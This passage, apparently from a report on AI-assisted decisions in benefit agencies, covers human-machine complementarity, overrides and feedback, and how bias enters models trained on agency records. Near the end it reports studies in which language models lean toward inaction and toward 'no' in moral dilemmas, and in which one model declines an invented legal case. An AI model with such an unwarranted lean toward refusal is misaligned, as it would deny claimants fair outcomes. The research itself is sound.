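An agency can make sure that agreed answers stand by reopening only the cases in which staff and machine disagree. Nobody then rechecks the 40 cases both got wrong, so the number of correct decisions cannot exceed 960. If staff may also change agreed answers, staff and machine together do better than either alone only if the net gain from overrides and the net gain from acceptances each exceed the net loss from those changes.

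### Seven sets of medical decisions

Campagner and colleagues checked their conditions against data from seven medical studies. In each, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the machine's answer and then made a final decision. Synergy appeared in three studies, and in all three the clinicians were at least slightly more accurate than the machine at the start. In a study of spinal X-rays, clinicians were right 79% of the time, the machine 78% and the two together 88%. Correct overrides outnumbered wrong ones by 45 to 9, which more than made up for the 16 right answers that the clinicians had shared with the machine but then abandoned.

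In each of the other four studies, the machine was more accurate than the people, who made more wrong overrides than correct ones. Radiologists reading knee scans, for example, made 202 correct overrides and 238 wrong ones. They were right 76% of the time alone and 77% with the machine's advice, while the machine alone was right 80% of the time.

Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong machine leads people to stop correcting it, but their counts suggest that people were instead ignoring its good advice, perhaps because they had already committed themselves to an answer. When only the radiologists were right, they kept their answer in 202 of 223 cases, but when only the machine was right, they accepted its answer in just 46 of 284. In each of the other three studies without synergy, clinicians likewise kept about 85% of their right answers and accepted no more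 than about 41% of the machine's. The pattern may not hold for real tools, because most of the seven studies used a simulated AI system and both studies with a real one found synergy.

If an agency replaces its staff's judgment with a fixed rule, such as following whichever of staff or machine is more confident, the decisions can be worse than those of the less accurate party alone. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that this will sometimes happen with any fixed rule that doesn't in effect always follow the same party. It is true even when both parties give calibrated probabilities, so that events they rate at 70% happen 70% of the time. Whether a rule works depends on how the two parties' errors coincide, which the agency has to find out from its own cases.

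Under their result, the only arrangement with a guarantee is one in which one party catches the other's obvious errors. For instance, a caseworker could follow the model except when it has plainly processed the wrong person's medical file.

### Why different errors matter more than high accuracy

The most accurate machine may not be the best partner for staff. Suppose a supplier offers a new model that gets 900 of the 1,000 cases right instead of 880. It is right in all 800 cases that staff get right and in 100 others, while both are wrong in the remaining 100. Staff cannot correct any of its errors, so a combination that keeps every answer on which staff and model agree can get at most 900 right. The old model, though less accurate, could reach 960 with the same staff.

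If staff accept the new model's corrections at the same rate as before, 110 in 160, they make about 869 right decisions, 11 fewer than with the old model. The agency could let the new model decide alone and get 900 right decisions, but the model would then be replacing staff rather than advising them.

Researchers usually measure this overlap as a correlation between errors. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, asked 145 people to classify distorted photographs and had image-recognition models do the same. The judgments of a person and a machine had a correlation of about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two machines. Adding a machine to a person could therefore help more than adding a second person, even when the machine was less accurate than either person. But when the gap in accuracy between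 people and machines was more than fairly narrow, a mixed pair did worse than two people or two machines, whichever were more accurate.

Doctors and language models have also made different errors. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with five language models on more than 2,000 written cases. When a model missed the right diagnosis altogether, a physician named it 30% to 38% of the time. A formula that combined one physician's list of diagnoses with one model's was more accurate than either, although most of the models were better than the average physician. The cases came from a teaching platform, whose editors may have preferred interesting ones. The models included GPT-4 and others of its generation, and current models are much stronger and probably leave physicians fewer errors to correct.

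In both studies, people and machines answered separately, and a formula combined their answers using weights learned from cases with known right answers. Nobody had to decide whether to follow advice, which made the task easier than a caseworker's. An agency could still use this method for estimates such as hours of work capacity if it had enough files with settled answers.

Newer evidence on whether people and machines make different errors is less encouraging. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared forecasts by people and by the language model GPT-5. The correlation between their errors was 0.96 on questions about future events and 0.22 on the results of 43 social science experiments. Some of the correlation on future events is probably unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The same would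 apply to predicting whether Lind will return to work within a year.

Byun and Wilder also worked out when a person can safely use a machine whose accuracy on the task is uncertain. For numerical estimates in their basic model, a guaranteed improvement is possible only if

shared error < machine signal × noise share

Shared error is the largest plausible covariance (how much two quantities move together) between the person's errors and the machine's. Machine signal is the smallest plausible covariance between the machine's prediction and the truth, and noise share is the fraction of the variance in the person's estimates that comes from error. If a quarter of the variance in caseworkers' estimates is error, the shared error must be less than a quarter of the machine signal. The more reliable the caseworkers are, the smaller the shared error must be relative to the machine signal. Errors that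 are uncorrelated or tend to go in opposite directions always meet the condition, as long as the machine signal is positive.

The researchers tried to make GPT-5's errors more different by changing its instructions. Only one of their 12 combinations of instruction and task turned a positive correlation negative. In that one, they asked for contrarian reasoning about the social science experiments. The model's own average squared error rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but the error of the combined forecast fell slightly, from 0.00510 to 0.00490.

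But language models don't simply repeat people's mistakes. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* examined 828 questions from Spanish entrance exams for medical and other health specialties. On 147 of them, the most popular answer among human candidates was wrong. Candidates got these questions right 24.4% of the time, and the models 79.5% of the time. The models were right 96.2% of the time on the rest, so the questions that misled people were harder for the models too.

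An agency can make the machine and the caseworker more likely to make different errors by giving them different evidence. It can also ask caseworkers for their own answer before they see the machine's, so that it can count how often each is right alone. A model trained to copy the same office's decisions is the least promising choice, because it is likely to share that office's errors.

### Feedback on outcomes

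Staff can learn when to overrule the machine only if they find out afterwards who was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, went back to the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and recorded what opportunities participants had to learn. The typical experiment had one session, about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback.

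Synergy averaged *g* = 0.12 where participants received this feedback and −0.17 where they did not. The difference was larger when the machine also explained its answers. Synergy was then 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. A plausible reason is that an explanation makes advice more persuasive whether or not the advice is right, and only feedback teaches people which explanations to believe.

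The evidence for this is thin. The figure of 0.30 is based on 24 results, and its range of uncertainty runs from −0.18 to 0.48. No experiment in the collection randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the papers with feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues say that such experiments are needed to show cause and effect.

Agencies would also find it hard to give caseworkers good feedback, which works best when it is quick and accurate. A caseworker who wrongly refuses Lind's claim may learn of the mistake a year later if Lind wins her appeal, and never if Lind gives up. Caseworkers who learn only from appeals would hear about some of their wrong refusals and almost none of their wrong approvals.

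If a panel has already settled the answers to a set of closed files for a noise audit, caseworkers can practise on those files with the machine's advice and learn after each one whether they or the machine had it right. The agency can then count correct and wrong overrides before and after the practice. This would cost little and would directly test whether practice helps its own caseworkers judge when to override the machine.

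### When the machine is stronger

If the machine decides better than staff and they can't improve on its decisions, there is a case for taking staff out of the decision. Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, ask why people should be involved at all, unless law or ethics requires it, if they improve simply by following a more accurate AI. In the 1,000-case example, the agency pays caseworkers to review every file and gets the same 880 right decisions the machine would have made alone.

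The case grows stronger as machines improve, because a review that was harmless becomes harmful unless staff change how they use the machine's advice. Suppose a new machine gets 960 of 1,000 cases right. Staff alone still get 800 right, but there are now only 30 cases that staff get right and the machine gets wrong, and 190 where the reverse is true. If staff treat disagreements as before, they override the machine correctly about 19 times and wrongly about 59 times. Reviewing every case then produces about 919 right decisions, 41 fewer than the machine alone.

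Accuracy is not the only aim. Vaccaro and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that people may still be worth having if they prevent rare but very harmful errors. In the earlier example, the machine gets 880 decisions right, and staff correct 50 of its errors but introduce 50 others. Suppose 20 of the errors they correct would have left someone without money for food, while only five of those they introduce do so. If the agency counts such an error as ten times as serious as any other, staff prevent harm worth 230 (20 × 10 + 30) and cause harm worth 95 (5 × 10 + 45). The combination is then clearly better than the machine alone, although both get 880 right. Staff could equally cause more harm than they prevent, so an agency that relies on this argument should classify and count its overrides.

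The law may also require an official to decide, or give the claimant a right to be heard by one. Augmentation is then the right measure, because the agency can't use the machine alone. But a duty to hear Lind doesn't require a caseworker to second-guess the machine on every routine claim. The agency could use deferral for those claims and spend the time saved on people who need a conversation.

An agency should also check how it established that the machine was stronger. If the test treated past decisions by the agency's own staff as the correct answers, and the model learned from the same kind of decisions, the model was marked correct for repeating staff mistakes. A caseworker who corrected such a mistake would have been marked wrong.

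## How past human errors enter a model trained on agency records

Training a model on an agency's own files raises the same difficulty as testing a model on them. The files reflect what officials decided, what they noticed and where they chose to look, and any of these can make the files differ from the truth. A developer can also choose the wrong thing for the model to predict. Fixing one of these problems can leave the others in place.

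### Labels that record a decision

Suppose an agency wants a model to predict who is entitled to a disability benefit. Its database doesn't record entitlement, only whether the benefit was "awarded" or "refused", so the developer uses that decision as the label. If a caseworker wrongly refused an applicant, her file trains the model to predict that similar people are not entitled. If she appealed and won, the result may be stored in a different database that the developer never sees.

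In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London screened applicants with a program that its author had adjusted until its grades closely matched those of the human selectors. The selectors had marked down women and applicants with non-European names, and the program did the same. In 1988 the Commission for Racial Equality, a public watchdog, found that the school had discriminated.

### Judgment bootstrapping

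A model that copies an official's judgments can still make better judgments than the official. In judgment bootstrapping, a researcher records one person's judgments on many cases and fits a formula that predicts those judgments from the facts in each file, without needing the true outcomes. The researcher then uses the formula in place of the person.

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) fitted a formula to the judgments of each of 29 clinical psychologists. The psychologists had used the 11 scores of a personality test to judge whether 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic. Measured against the patients' actual diagnoses, 86% of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they copied. When Goldberg built the formulas from a tenth of the files and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate 72% of the time. The gain was small, as the average correlation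 with the diagnosis was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the formulas.

A pair of equations, slightly simplified here, shows where the gain comes from:

formula's accuracy = *G* × *R*

psychologist's accuracy = *G* × *R* × *S* + pattern skill

*R* is the accuracy of the best possible weighted sum of the test scores, and *G* measures how closely the psychologist's own weighting agrees with the best one. *S* measures how closely the psychologist sticks to that weighting from file to file. Pattern skill is whatever the psychologist gets right that no weighted sum can express. Goldberg's averages were 0.68 for *G*, 0.46 for *R* and 0.77 for *S*. The formula's accuracy is *G* times *R*, or about 0.31. Inconsistency lowers the psychologist's accuracy by about 0.07 from that level, and pattern skill raises it by only about 0.05.

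*G* appears in both equations, so a psychologist who gives a test score too much weight passes that mistake on to the formula. Goldberg quotes a warning by Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that misconceptions shared by all the judges will survive in the model. He also found that modelling gave no benefit once he had averaged the judgments of all 29 psychologists, presumably because averaging had already removed most of the noise. The average had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnosis, and the formula modelled on it had a correlation of 0.33.

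Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared formulas copied from experts' judgments with even simpler ones. On Goldberg's data, random weights with only their direction fixed in advance scored 0.30, and equal weights 0.34. In another study, graduate students predicted other students' grades with an accuracy of 0.33. Formulas copied from them reached 0.50, random weights 0.51 and equal weights 0.60. Dawes concluded that experts are good at choosing which facts to look at and bad at combining them. Copying caseworkers' weighting therefore risks importing their errors for little or no gain over a simple checklist.

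### Irregular address histories

Copying past decisions can make a shared error worse. In an invented example, all 1,000 claimants are eligible. Of these, 800 have ordinary address histories and 200 have irregular ones, perhaps because they have stayed with relatives or in hostels. Staff wrongly refuse 5% of the 800 and 60% of the 200. The agency trains a model to give each profile the decision most caseworkers gave it. The second column of figures shows what would happen if staff refused 40% of the 200 instead.

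| Wrong refusals | Staff refuse 60% of irregular histories | Staff refuse 40% of irregular histories |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, ordinary histories (800 people) | 40 | 40 |
| Staff, irregular histories (200 people) | 120 | 80 |
| Staff, total | 160 | 120 |
| Model, ordinary histories | 0 | 0 |
| Model, irregular histories | 200 | 0 |
| Model, total | 200 | 0 |

In both cases the model corrects the 40 scattered errors among people with ordinary histories. Among the other 200 people, it refuses everyone in the first case, where staff refused 60%, and no one in the second, where staff refused 40%. When staff decided the first case, 80 of the 200 got their benefit, and a refused claimant could apply again and meet a different caseworker, whereas the model would refuse the same profile every time.

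The agency could not tell from a noise audit alone whether its model is harmless or disastrous. If every caseworker is equally likely to refuse an irregular file, two of them will disagree on 48% of such files whether the refusal rate is 40% or 60% (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). The agency can tell the difference only if it knows from another source that these claimants were eligible.

Instead of following the majority decision, the agency could use the model's estimated probability of refusal, which is 60% here, and refuse only above 70%. That would prevent all 200 refusals, but only because the example contains nobody who is ineligible. The estimate is still a prediction of what staff would do.

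### Targets that stand in for the agency's aim

A model can also learn from accurate labels that measure the wrong thing. The best-documented public-sector case is from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency. The IRS audits some of the people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a large cash benefit for low-income workers. Audit selection is largely automated and does not use race, which the agency does not record.

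*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers for tax year 2014. Most of the analysis covers people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit. In that group, the IRS audited Black claimants at a higher rate than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax.

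To find out why, the researchers used tax returns that the IRS had picked at random for detailed audits, so they knew the true errors for honest and dishonest taxpayers alike. They ranked these returns in different ways and simulated auditing the top 1.45%, the share of credit claims that the IRS actually audits.

| How returns are ranked | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
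|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Public documents describe the main selection program as a search for people who don't qualify for credits, and a model trained with that target produces audit rates close to the actual ones. When the target is all underreported tax, the racial disparity reverses. The two targets select returns with different errors. Of the returns with the largest credit overclaims, 80% listed a child whom the taxpayer had no right to claim, an error that was more common among Black claimants. Of the returns with the most underreported tax, 86% understated business income, and the taxpayers who underreported the most were disproportionately not Black.

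The disparity in these figures resulted largely from the choice of which kind of wrongdoing to pursue, and it could arise without any prejudiced caseworker. The choice had some basis, since the US government treats these credits as programmes at high risk of improper payments. But if an agency's real aim is to recover unpaid tax, it has trained its model on a poor proxy. Better data about overclaimed credits would not remove the disparity, because even a perfect ranking of true overclaims selects Black claimants almost twice as often as others.

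### Records that exist only where officials looked

Fraud units and police learn the truth only about the cases they examine. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) proved that a model trained on such records can reverse any prejudice that guided the choice of cases, rather than inherit it as many people expect. The result depends on what the developer does with the cases nobody examined.

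Suppose two groups, A and B, each contain 100 claims, all with identical recorded facts. In each group, 20 claimants sounded evasive on the telephone, but nobody recorded this. Ten of those 20 committed fraud, as did four of the other 80, so the true fraud rate is 14% in both groups. Officials investigate only the evasive claimants in group A, but they are prejudiced against group B and investigate everyone in it.

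| What the model learns to predict | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, using investigated claims only | 50% | 14% |
| Whether officials investigate, using all claims | 20% | 100% |
| Fraud found, counting uninvestigated claims as honest | 10% | 14% |

A model trained only on investigated claims rates group A as riskier, because officials picked out the worst cases from that group. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. A model trained on either of the other labels inherits the prejudice against group B. The same reasoning applies where prejudice produces fewer records of a group. If a manager hires only exceptional applicants from one group, the records will show that group performing exceptionally well.

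Rambachan and Roth illustrated the result with records from New York's "stop, question and frisk" programme, under which police stopped and searched people on the street. They took actual searches from 2008 to 2013, deleted some of the results to simulate officers with different levels of prejudice, and retrained their models. As the simulated prejudice against Black pedestrians grew, the model trained on the remaining searches placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half. Models trained on the other two labels placed more of them there.

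This is a sound objection to the slogan, but it does not show that biased records are safe. In the example, the model that favours group B overstates group A's risk by 36 percentage points. The bias reverses only if officials have useful private information. If an evasive tone did not help predict fraud, investigated claims in both groups would show the same rate of fraud and the bias would not reverse. The proof also assumes that investigators record what they find without bias. An investigator who distrusts group B may record an honest mistake as fraud, which puts the prejudice in the label.

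The last row of the table has the most practical lesson for a deployer. Filling empty outcome fields with "no fraud" changes what the model predicts and reintroduces the old pattern of investigation, even though it looks like routine data cleaning.

### Inputs written by observers

Prejudice can also enter through the facts recorded about a case. The examiner who saw Lind for half an hour might write that she "sat comfortably throughout", unaware that she had taken painkillers. Another examiner might write the same words about everybody. A model that takes the report as input has no information about how the examiner arrived at the phrase.

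Many inputs in New York's stop records depend on the officer's judgment. Officers gave a reason for each stop, and one option was behaviour suggesting a drug transaction. An officer who chooses that reason more readily for Black pedestrians creates different inputs from the same conduct, depending on the person's race.

Suppose officers record the same reason for searching white and Black pedestrians, but on weaker grounds when the pedestrian is Black. As a result, these searches find contraband on 30% of white pedestrians and 10% of Black pedestrians. A model trained on true search results and given each person's race could learn the difference. Without race, it would estimate about 20% for both groups, if equal numbers of each were searched, and so overstate the risk for Black pedestrians. Accurate labels therefore don't fully protect a model from bias in the reasons officers record.

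Some of what people write is still worth keeping. Dawes describes a study by Hillel Einhorn in which expert doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded specific features and then rated overall severity. The ratings did not predict how long patients lived, but a formula using the features did. An agency could likewise ask Lind's examiner how long Lind sat, whether she shifted position and when she had last taken medication, instead of asking whether she seemed comfortable.

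### Quick choices and deliberate ones

Files also differ in how much thought went into them. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, argue that data from quick, automatic choices carry more bias than data from deliberate ones. Stereotypes work fast, so they affect a hurried person more than one who has time to reconsider. In a simplified version of their model, an option associated with an outsider appears in people's choices as if its value were

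apparent value = considered value × (1 − *b*)

where *b* is larger when people choose quickly. A developer sees only the choices, and so mistakes the apparent value for the considered one.

In one experiment, 981 people each chose four films from a list. Each film was recommended by an invented stranger, whose randomly assigned name suggested a race and gender. Some participants had 15 minutes and were told that this was plenty. Others had five minutes and saw a clock counting down in milliseconds. The unhurried participants favoured recommenders from their own group by 1.4 percentage points, and the hurried ones by 3.1 points. The researchers then trained a separate ranking model on each set of choices. The model trained on hurried choices ranked films recommended by the user's own group 2.7 places above the others, while the model trained on unhurried choices ranked them about one place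 higher.

In a second experiment, with 753 white men, the participants showed no statistically significant preference for their own group in either condition, and the estimate was slightly lower for the hurried participants (0.5 points) than for the unhurried ones (0.8). The models still favoured the participants' own group, by 3.3 places when trained on hurried choices and 1.9 when trained on unhurried ones. Agan and colleagues explain that a model can show a bias that is hard to detect in the choices because it averages over people and films, which removes much of the random variation that hides a small preference, and because ranking can magnify a small difference. This doesn't explain why the model trained on hurried choices was more biased when the hurried participants were not, so the second experiment gives the theory only weak support.

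A registration by Agan (2025), also titled *Automating Automaticity*, describes a larger repeat with two experiments of 1,600 white men each. Each experiment is large enough to detect a difference of 2.1 points between hurried and unhurried participants. The original experiment found a difference of 1.7 points, so even the repeat could miss the effect unless its new one-minute condition produces a larger one.

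Agan and colleagues also audited two Facebook algorithms. News Feed, which orders friends' posts, draws on behaviour such as scrolling and liking. People You May Know suggests new friends, whom users said they chose with more thought. Among 662 US users, News Feed ranked posts by people of the user's own race 1.19 places higher than other posts the user had rated as equally interesting. The researchers found no such gap in the friend suggestions. They found a similar pattern when they compared Hindus and Muslims among 200 users in India. However, the two algorithms differ in many other ways, and the researchers could not see how either works.

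Only part of this carries over to caseworkers. Choosing a film involves no legal test, written reasons or appeal, and participants were free to follow their tastes. Deliberate decisions can also be prejudiced, particularly if an office's guidance is. However, caseworkers with long queues decide quickly, and the Arkansas traffic judges became harsher over a session only in hearings that lasted about a minute. It is reasonable to suspect, but not to assume, that a model trained on two-minute decisions will be more biased than one trained on carefully reasoned ones.

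An agency can test this on its own files. It could take a random sample of quickly decided files, have staff decide them again with ample time, train one model on the original decisions and another on the new ones, and compare the results by group. Both models should use the same files because staff spend longer on harder cases, so comparing quick decisions with slow ones from different files would mislead. Agan and colleagues propose a similar correction for online platforms, in which a second model predicts where people's quick behaviour differs from what they prefer on reflection. This requires considered answers for only a small sample.

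### Remedies and their costs

The strongest remedy is to find out what was true without relying on the original decision. The IRS study used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers. These audits check a return almost line by line, so the agency conducts few of them, and they made up about 2% of its audits for tax year 2014. They also put many honest people through an intrusive procedure.

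Canada's immigration department (IRCC) uses a check that takes less work. According to its *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), software can find a visitor visa applicant eligible but can never refuse one, and the department sends some of these positive findings to officers for full review. The review can reveal wrong approvals, but it does not examine the officers' own refusals.

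Where no outcome exists, as with Lind's reason for filing late, several reviewers can decide the same files again to create better labels. At 40 minutes a file, five reviewers would need about 6,700 hours for 2,000 files, or roughly four full-time staff for a year. This work is wasted if the reviewers share the original error. In the address example, a majority of five caseworkers who each refuse 60% of irregular files would refuse 68% of them, a worse result than one caseworker's. Reviewers need something the first caseworkers lacked, such as more time or appeal decisions for comparison.

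An agency that already has the outcome data can change the model's target without collecting more, but the change can affect the work that follows. In simulations by Elzayn and colleagues, returns chosen for predicted total underreporting averaged $10,164 in underreporting, compared with $5,952 for those chosen for predicted credit overclaims. The extra money would come from examining business accounts, which costs more per audit than checking whether a child lives with a claimant. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* puts the average audit of a credit recipient at only five hours.

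Expensive audits can still raise more than they cost. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an extra dollar spent auditing people in the top tenth of incomes brings in more than $12, against $5 for people with below-median incomes. Those figures compare income groups, so they don't directly measure what a new target for credit claimants would yield. The new target would also leave a disparity in the other direction, which the IRS would have to justify by the amounts of tax at stake.

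Removing an input takes little work and sometimes succeeds. If the developer deletes address history from the invented claims, the training data contain 1,000 identical profiles, of which staff refused 16%, and the model approves them all. But if the law requires a period of residence, the deletion removes a relevant fact. The model may also infer the deleted input from others, such as a string of different postcodes. The IRS figures show that leaving out race does not prevent a racial disparity. Rambachan and Roth point out that including group membership can sometimes reduce discrimination, although the law may forbid it. Correcting an input, for example by replacing an examiner's impressions with specific observations, keeps more information but takes staff time on every file.

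Without an audit by group, an agency may never learn that its model is biased, though the audit itself doesn't remove the bias. In the first version of the address example, the model wrongly refuses 20% of eligible claimants overall, but 0% in one group and 100% in the other. Such an audit needs data on group membership, which many agencies don't hold and some claimants won't want to give. Elzayn and colleagues had to estimate race from names and neighbourhoods, which is one reason their main result is a range. The audit should also compare people whose true circumstances are alike, since a raw difference in refusal rates may reflect a difference in eligibility.

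### Whether a model's bias is easier to correct than a person's

These remedies all assume that somebody can examine the model, change it and examine it again. That ability is the best argument for training a model even on imperfect records. Elzayn and colleagues could replace the IRS's target with another and calculate who would then face an audit. Nobody can rerun ten years of human inspectors' decisions with a different aim. At St George's, the program stored its penalties as numbers that an investigator could read, whereas a human selector might apply such penalties and sincerely deny it. Similarly, in Agan and colleagues' second experiment, the models revealed a preference that the researchers could not reliably detect in people's choices.

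The advantage depends on access. The IRS keeps its selection methods confidential so that taxpayers can't evade them, and the researchers saw them only because the agency agreed to cooperate. A supplier may refuse such access. A correctable model is also no better than an uncorrected official until someone has the authority and budget to correct it, and meanwhile it applies its error to every file.

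Some disparities remain even after the data are fully corrected. Abeba Birhane argues in an entry for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that algorithms formalise existing hierarchies and favour the status quo over structural change. The US tax credit gives this criticism some support. Its rules prevent people from claiming an unmarried partner's child, even if they help support the child. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that this rule, combined with lower marriage rates among Black Americans, probably helps explain why Black claimants more often claim a child in error. Even a model that detected these errors perfectly would be enforcing the law as written, which only the legislature can change.

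## Human-like errors in language models that read case files

An agency that buys a language model to read Rosa Lind's 240 pages of medical evidence has not trained it on its own records. The model can't have learned the office's habits from those records, but it can still make mistakes that people make, because human error can enter at three stages. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in a huge collection of mostly human writing, which is called pretraining. They then tune it on examples of good answers, and often on people's ratings of its answers. Finally, a caseworker types a question, which may include an opinion.

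### Pretraining and tuning

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested whether pretraining or finetuning has more influence on a model's biases. They used two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had finetuned them on different collections of instructions and answers. The finetuned versions had different biases. In an experiment they call cross-tuning, the researchers finetuned each pretrained model on both collections. They trained each of the four combinations three times, changing only the random settings, and scored the resulting 12 models on 32 cognitive biases.

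Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same tuning data, which suggests that the tuning data did not determine the biases. On a measure of how well the models fit their groups, where 1 is a perfect fit, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104, grouping by tuning data 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned. Even the pretraining score of 0.104 is low, so the groups overlapped a good deal.

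Tuning still mattered in one test of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03 before tuning. After their developers tuned them, they scored −0.32 and 0.50. Most of the cross-tuned models leaned the same way as the tuned version of their own base model, so tuning brought out the bias, but the pretrained model largely determined its direction. The experiment can't show that human writing caused the difference between OLMo and T5, because they also differ in architecture.

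### A preference for inaction and for "no"

Other evidence points to tuning. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, gave the same dilemmas to language models and people in four experiments, which Dolan (2025) describes in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. In the first, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1-Instruct and 285 people from a representative US sample answered 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems that set self-interest against the common good. In the moral dilemmas, the models showed a stronger omission bias than people did, endorsing inaction more often even when acting might have helped more people.

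The second experiment, with 474 new participants, reworded the dilemmas without changing the choice. People's answers stayed fairly stable, while the models tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. In an earlier version of the paper by Cheung and colleagues, GPT-4o is an exception to this second bias. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) summarises the effect of wording as a 45% shift in responses for the models and 5% for people. The third experiment found both biases in responses to everyday dilemmas from an internet forum.

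A caseworker could ask "Should the agency accept this late form?" or "Should the agency reject this late form?" A model that leans towards "no" is more likely to recommend against Lind under the first wording and for her under the second. The effect of omission bias is harder to predict, because doing nothing means no payment for a new claimant but continued payments for someone already on the benefit. No statute settled the dilemmas, so either bias may be larger or smaller in benefit decisions.

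The fourth experiment compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version showed both biases. Neither the version with pretraining only nor a version tuned on data from psychology experiments did. Maier attributes the biases to tuning towards what the company and its users considered good behaviour for a chatbot. This doesn't necessarily contradict the cross-tuning result, because the two experiments measured different biases and varied different things. Itzhak and colleagues compared two collections of tuning data, whereas Cheung and colleagues compared chatbot tuning with none. A deployer can't rerun pretraining or tuning on a model it has bought, and this evidence doesn't let it predict the biases from a supplier's description, so it has to test the finished product.

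### Which human biases appear in which models

The broadest survey, *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025), tested 45 models on eight biases. The models included GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3. The researchers generated 27,500 prompts from 220 scenarios and collected more than 2.8 million answers. Between 17.8% and 57.3% of answers fitted the bias under test, depending on the model. Larger models generally gave fewer such answers.

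Some of the answers counted as biased are defensible, so these figures are not error rates. In one example, the model has to choose which of two people is the therapist, the one in overalls or the one in a dress shirt. Choosing the person in the dress shirt counts as biased, although clothes are some evidence of a person's job.

More detailed prompts reduced most of the biases, in one case by up to 14.9%. But they increased overattribution by up to 8.8%. This tendency to explain behaviour by character instead of circumstances matters in benefit cases, where a late form can look like carelessness.

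Legal examples show that a model can have less of one human bias and more of another. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1 and ChatGPT 5 (Instant and Thinking) short invented cases, each in two versions that differed in one detail.

| Detail that changed | Effect on people in earlier studies | Effect on the models |
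|---|---|---|
| The defendant company is prestigious | Compensation 3 times as high | 1.57 to 3.02 times as high |
| The expert witness comes from a less prestigious university | Death sentence 1.5 points likelier on a 10-point scale | 0.1 to 0.6 points likelier |
| The person rated has had her tablet broken | Moral character 0.5 points higher on a 9-point scale | 0.5 to 1.9 points higher |

The effects of prestige were mostly smaller in the models than in people, but the tendency to think better of someone because she is a victim was stronger in four of the five models. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from other experiments with different wording, and Liu averaged only ten valid answers per version. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer the expert witness case.

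Some human biases appear in reverse in language models. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested seven models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families on 30 management decisions. All seven showed the same anchoring bias as people, and their answers moved towards an irrelevant number by an average of 16% of the answer scale. But when Kraishan described the same options as gains or as losses, the models' choices moved in the opposite direction from people's, by 34% of the scale. An agency that checks only for the human bias would miss this reversed effect.

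Models released later in 2026 look better on simple tests. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two open models. In one experiment, Jhang put an irrelevant random number before a factual question. On an index where 0 means no effect and 1 means the answer moves as far as the number does, the small open model Qwen3-8B scored 0.946, while GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 scored close to 0. All five models were almost exactly right on problems where people often neglect base rates, such as estimating the chance that someone who tests positive has a condition that affects only 1% of people.

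But GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash could already answer many of the questions in the anchoring test from their training data, whereas nobody can look up how many hours Lind is able to work. The base-rate problems also included every number needed, which a case file rarely does.

### Opinions and earlier decisions in the prompt

Newer models can still make errors when the question contains a mistaken opinion. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built small fictional worlds of 19 to 29 very short documents, which ten models had to search to answer a question. In one experiment, the user suggested a wrong answer at the start.

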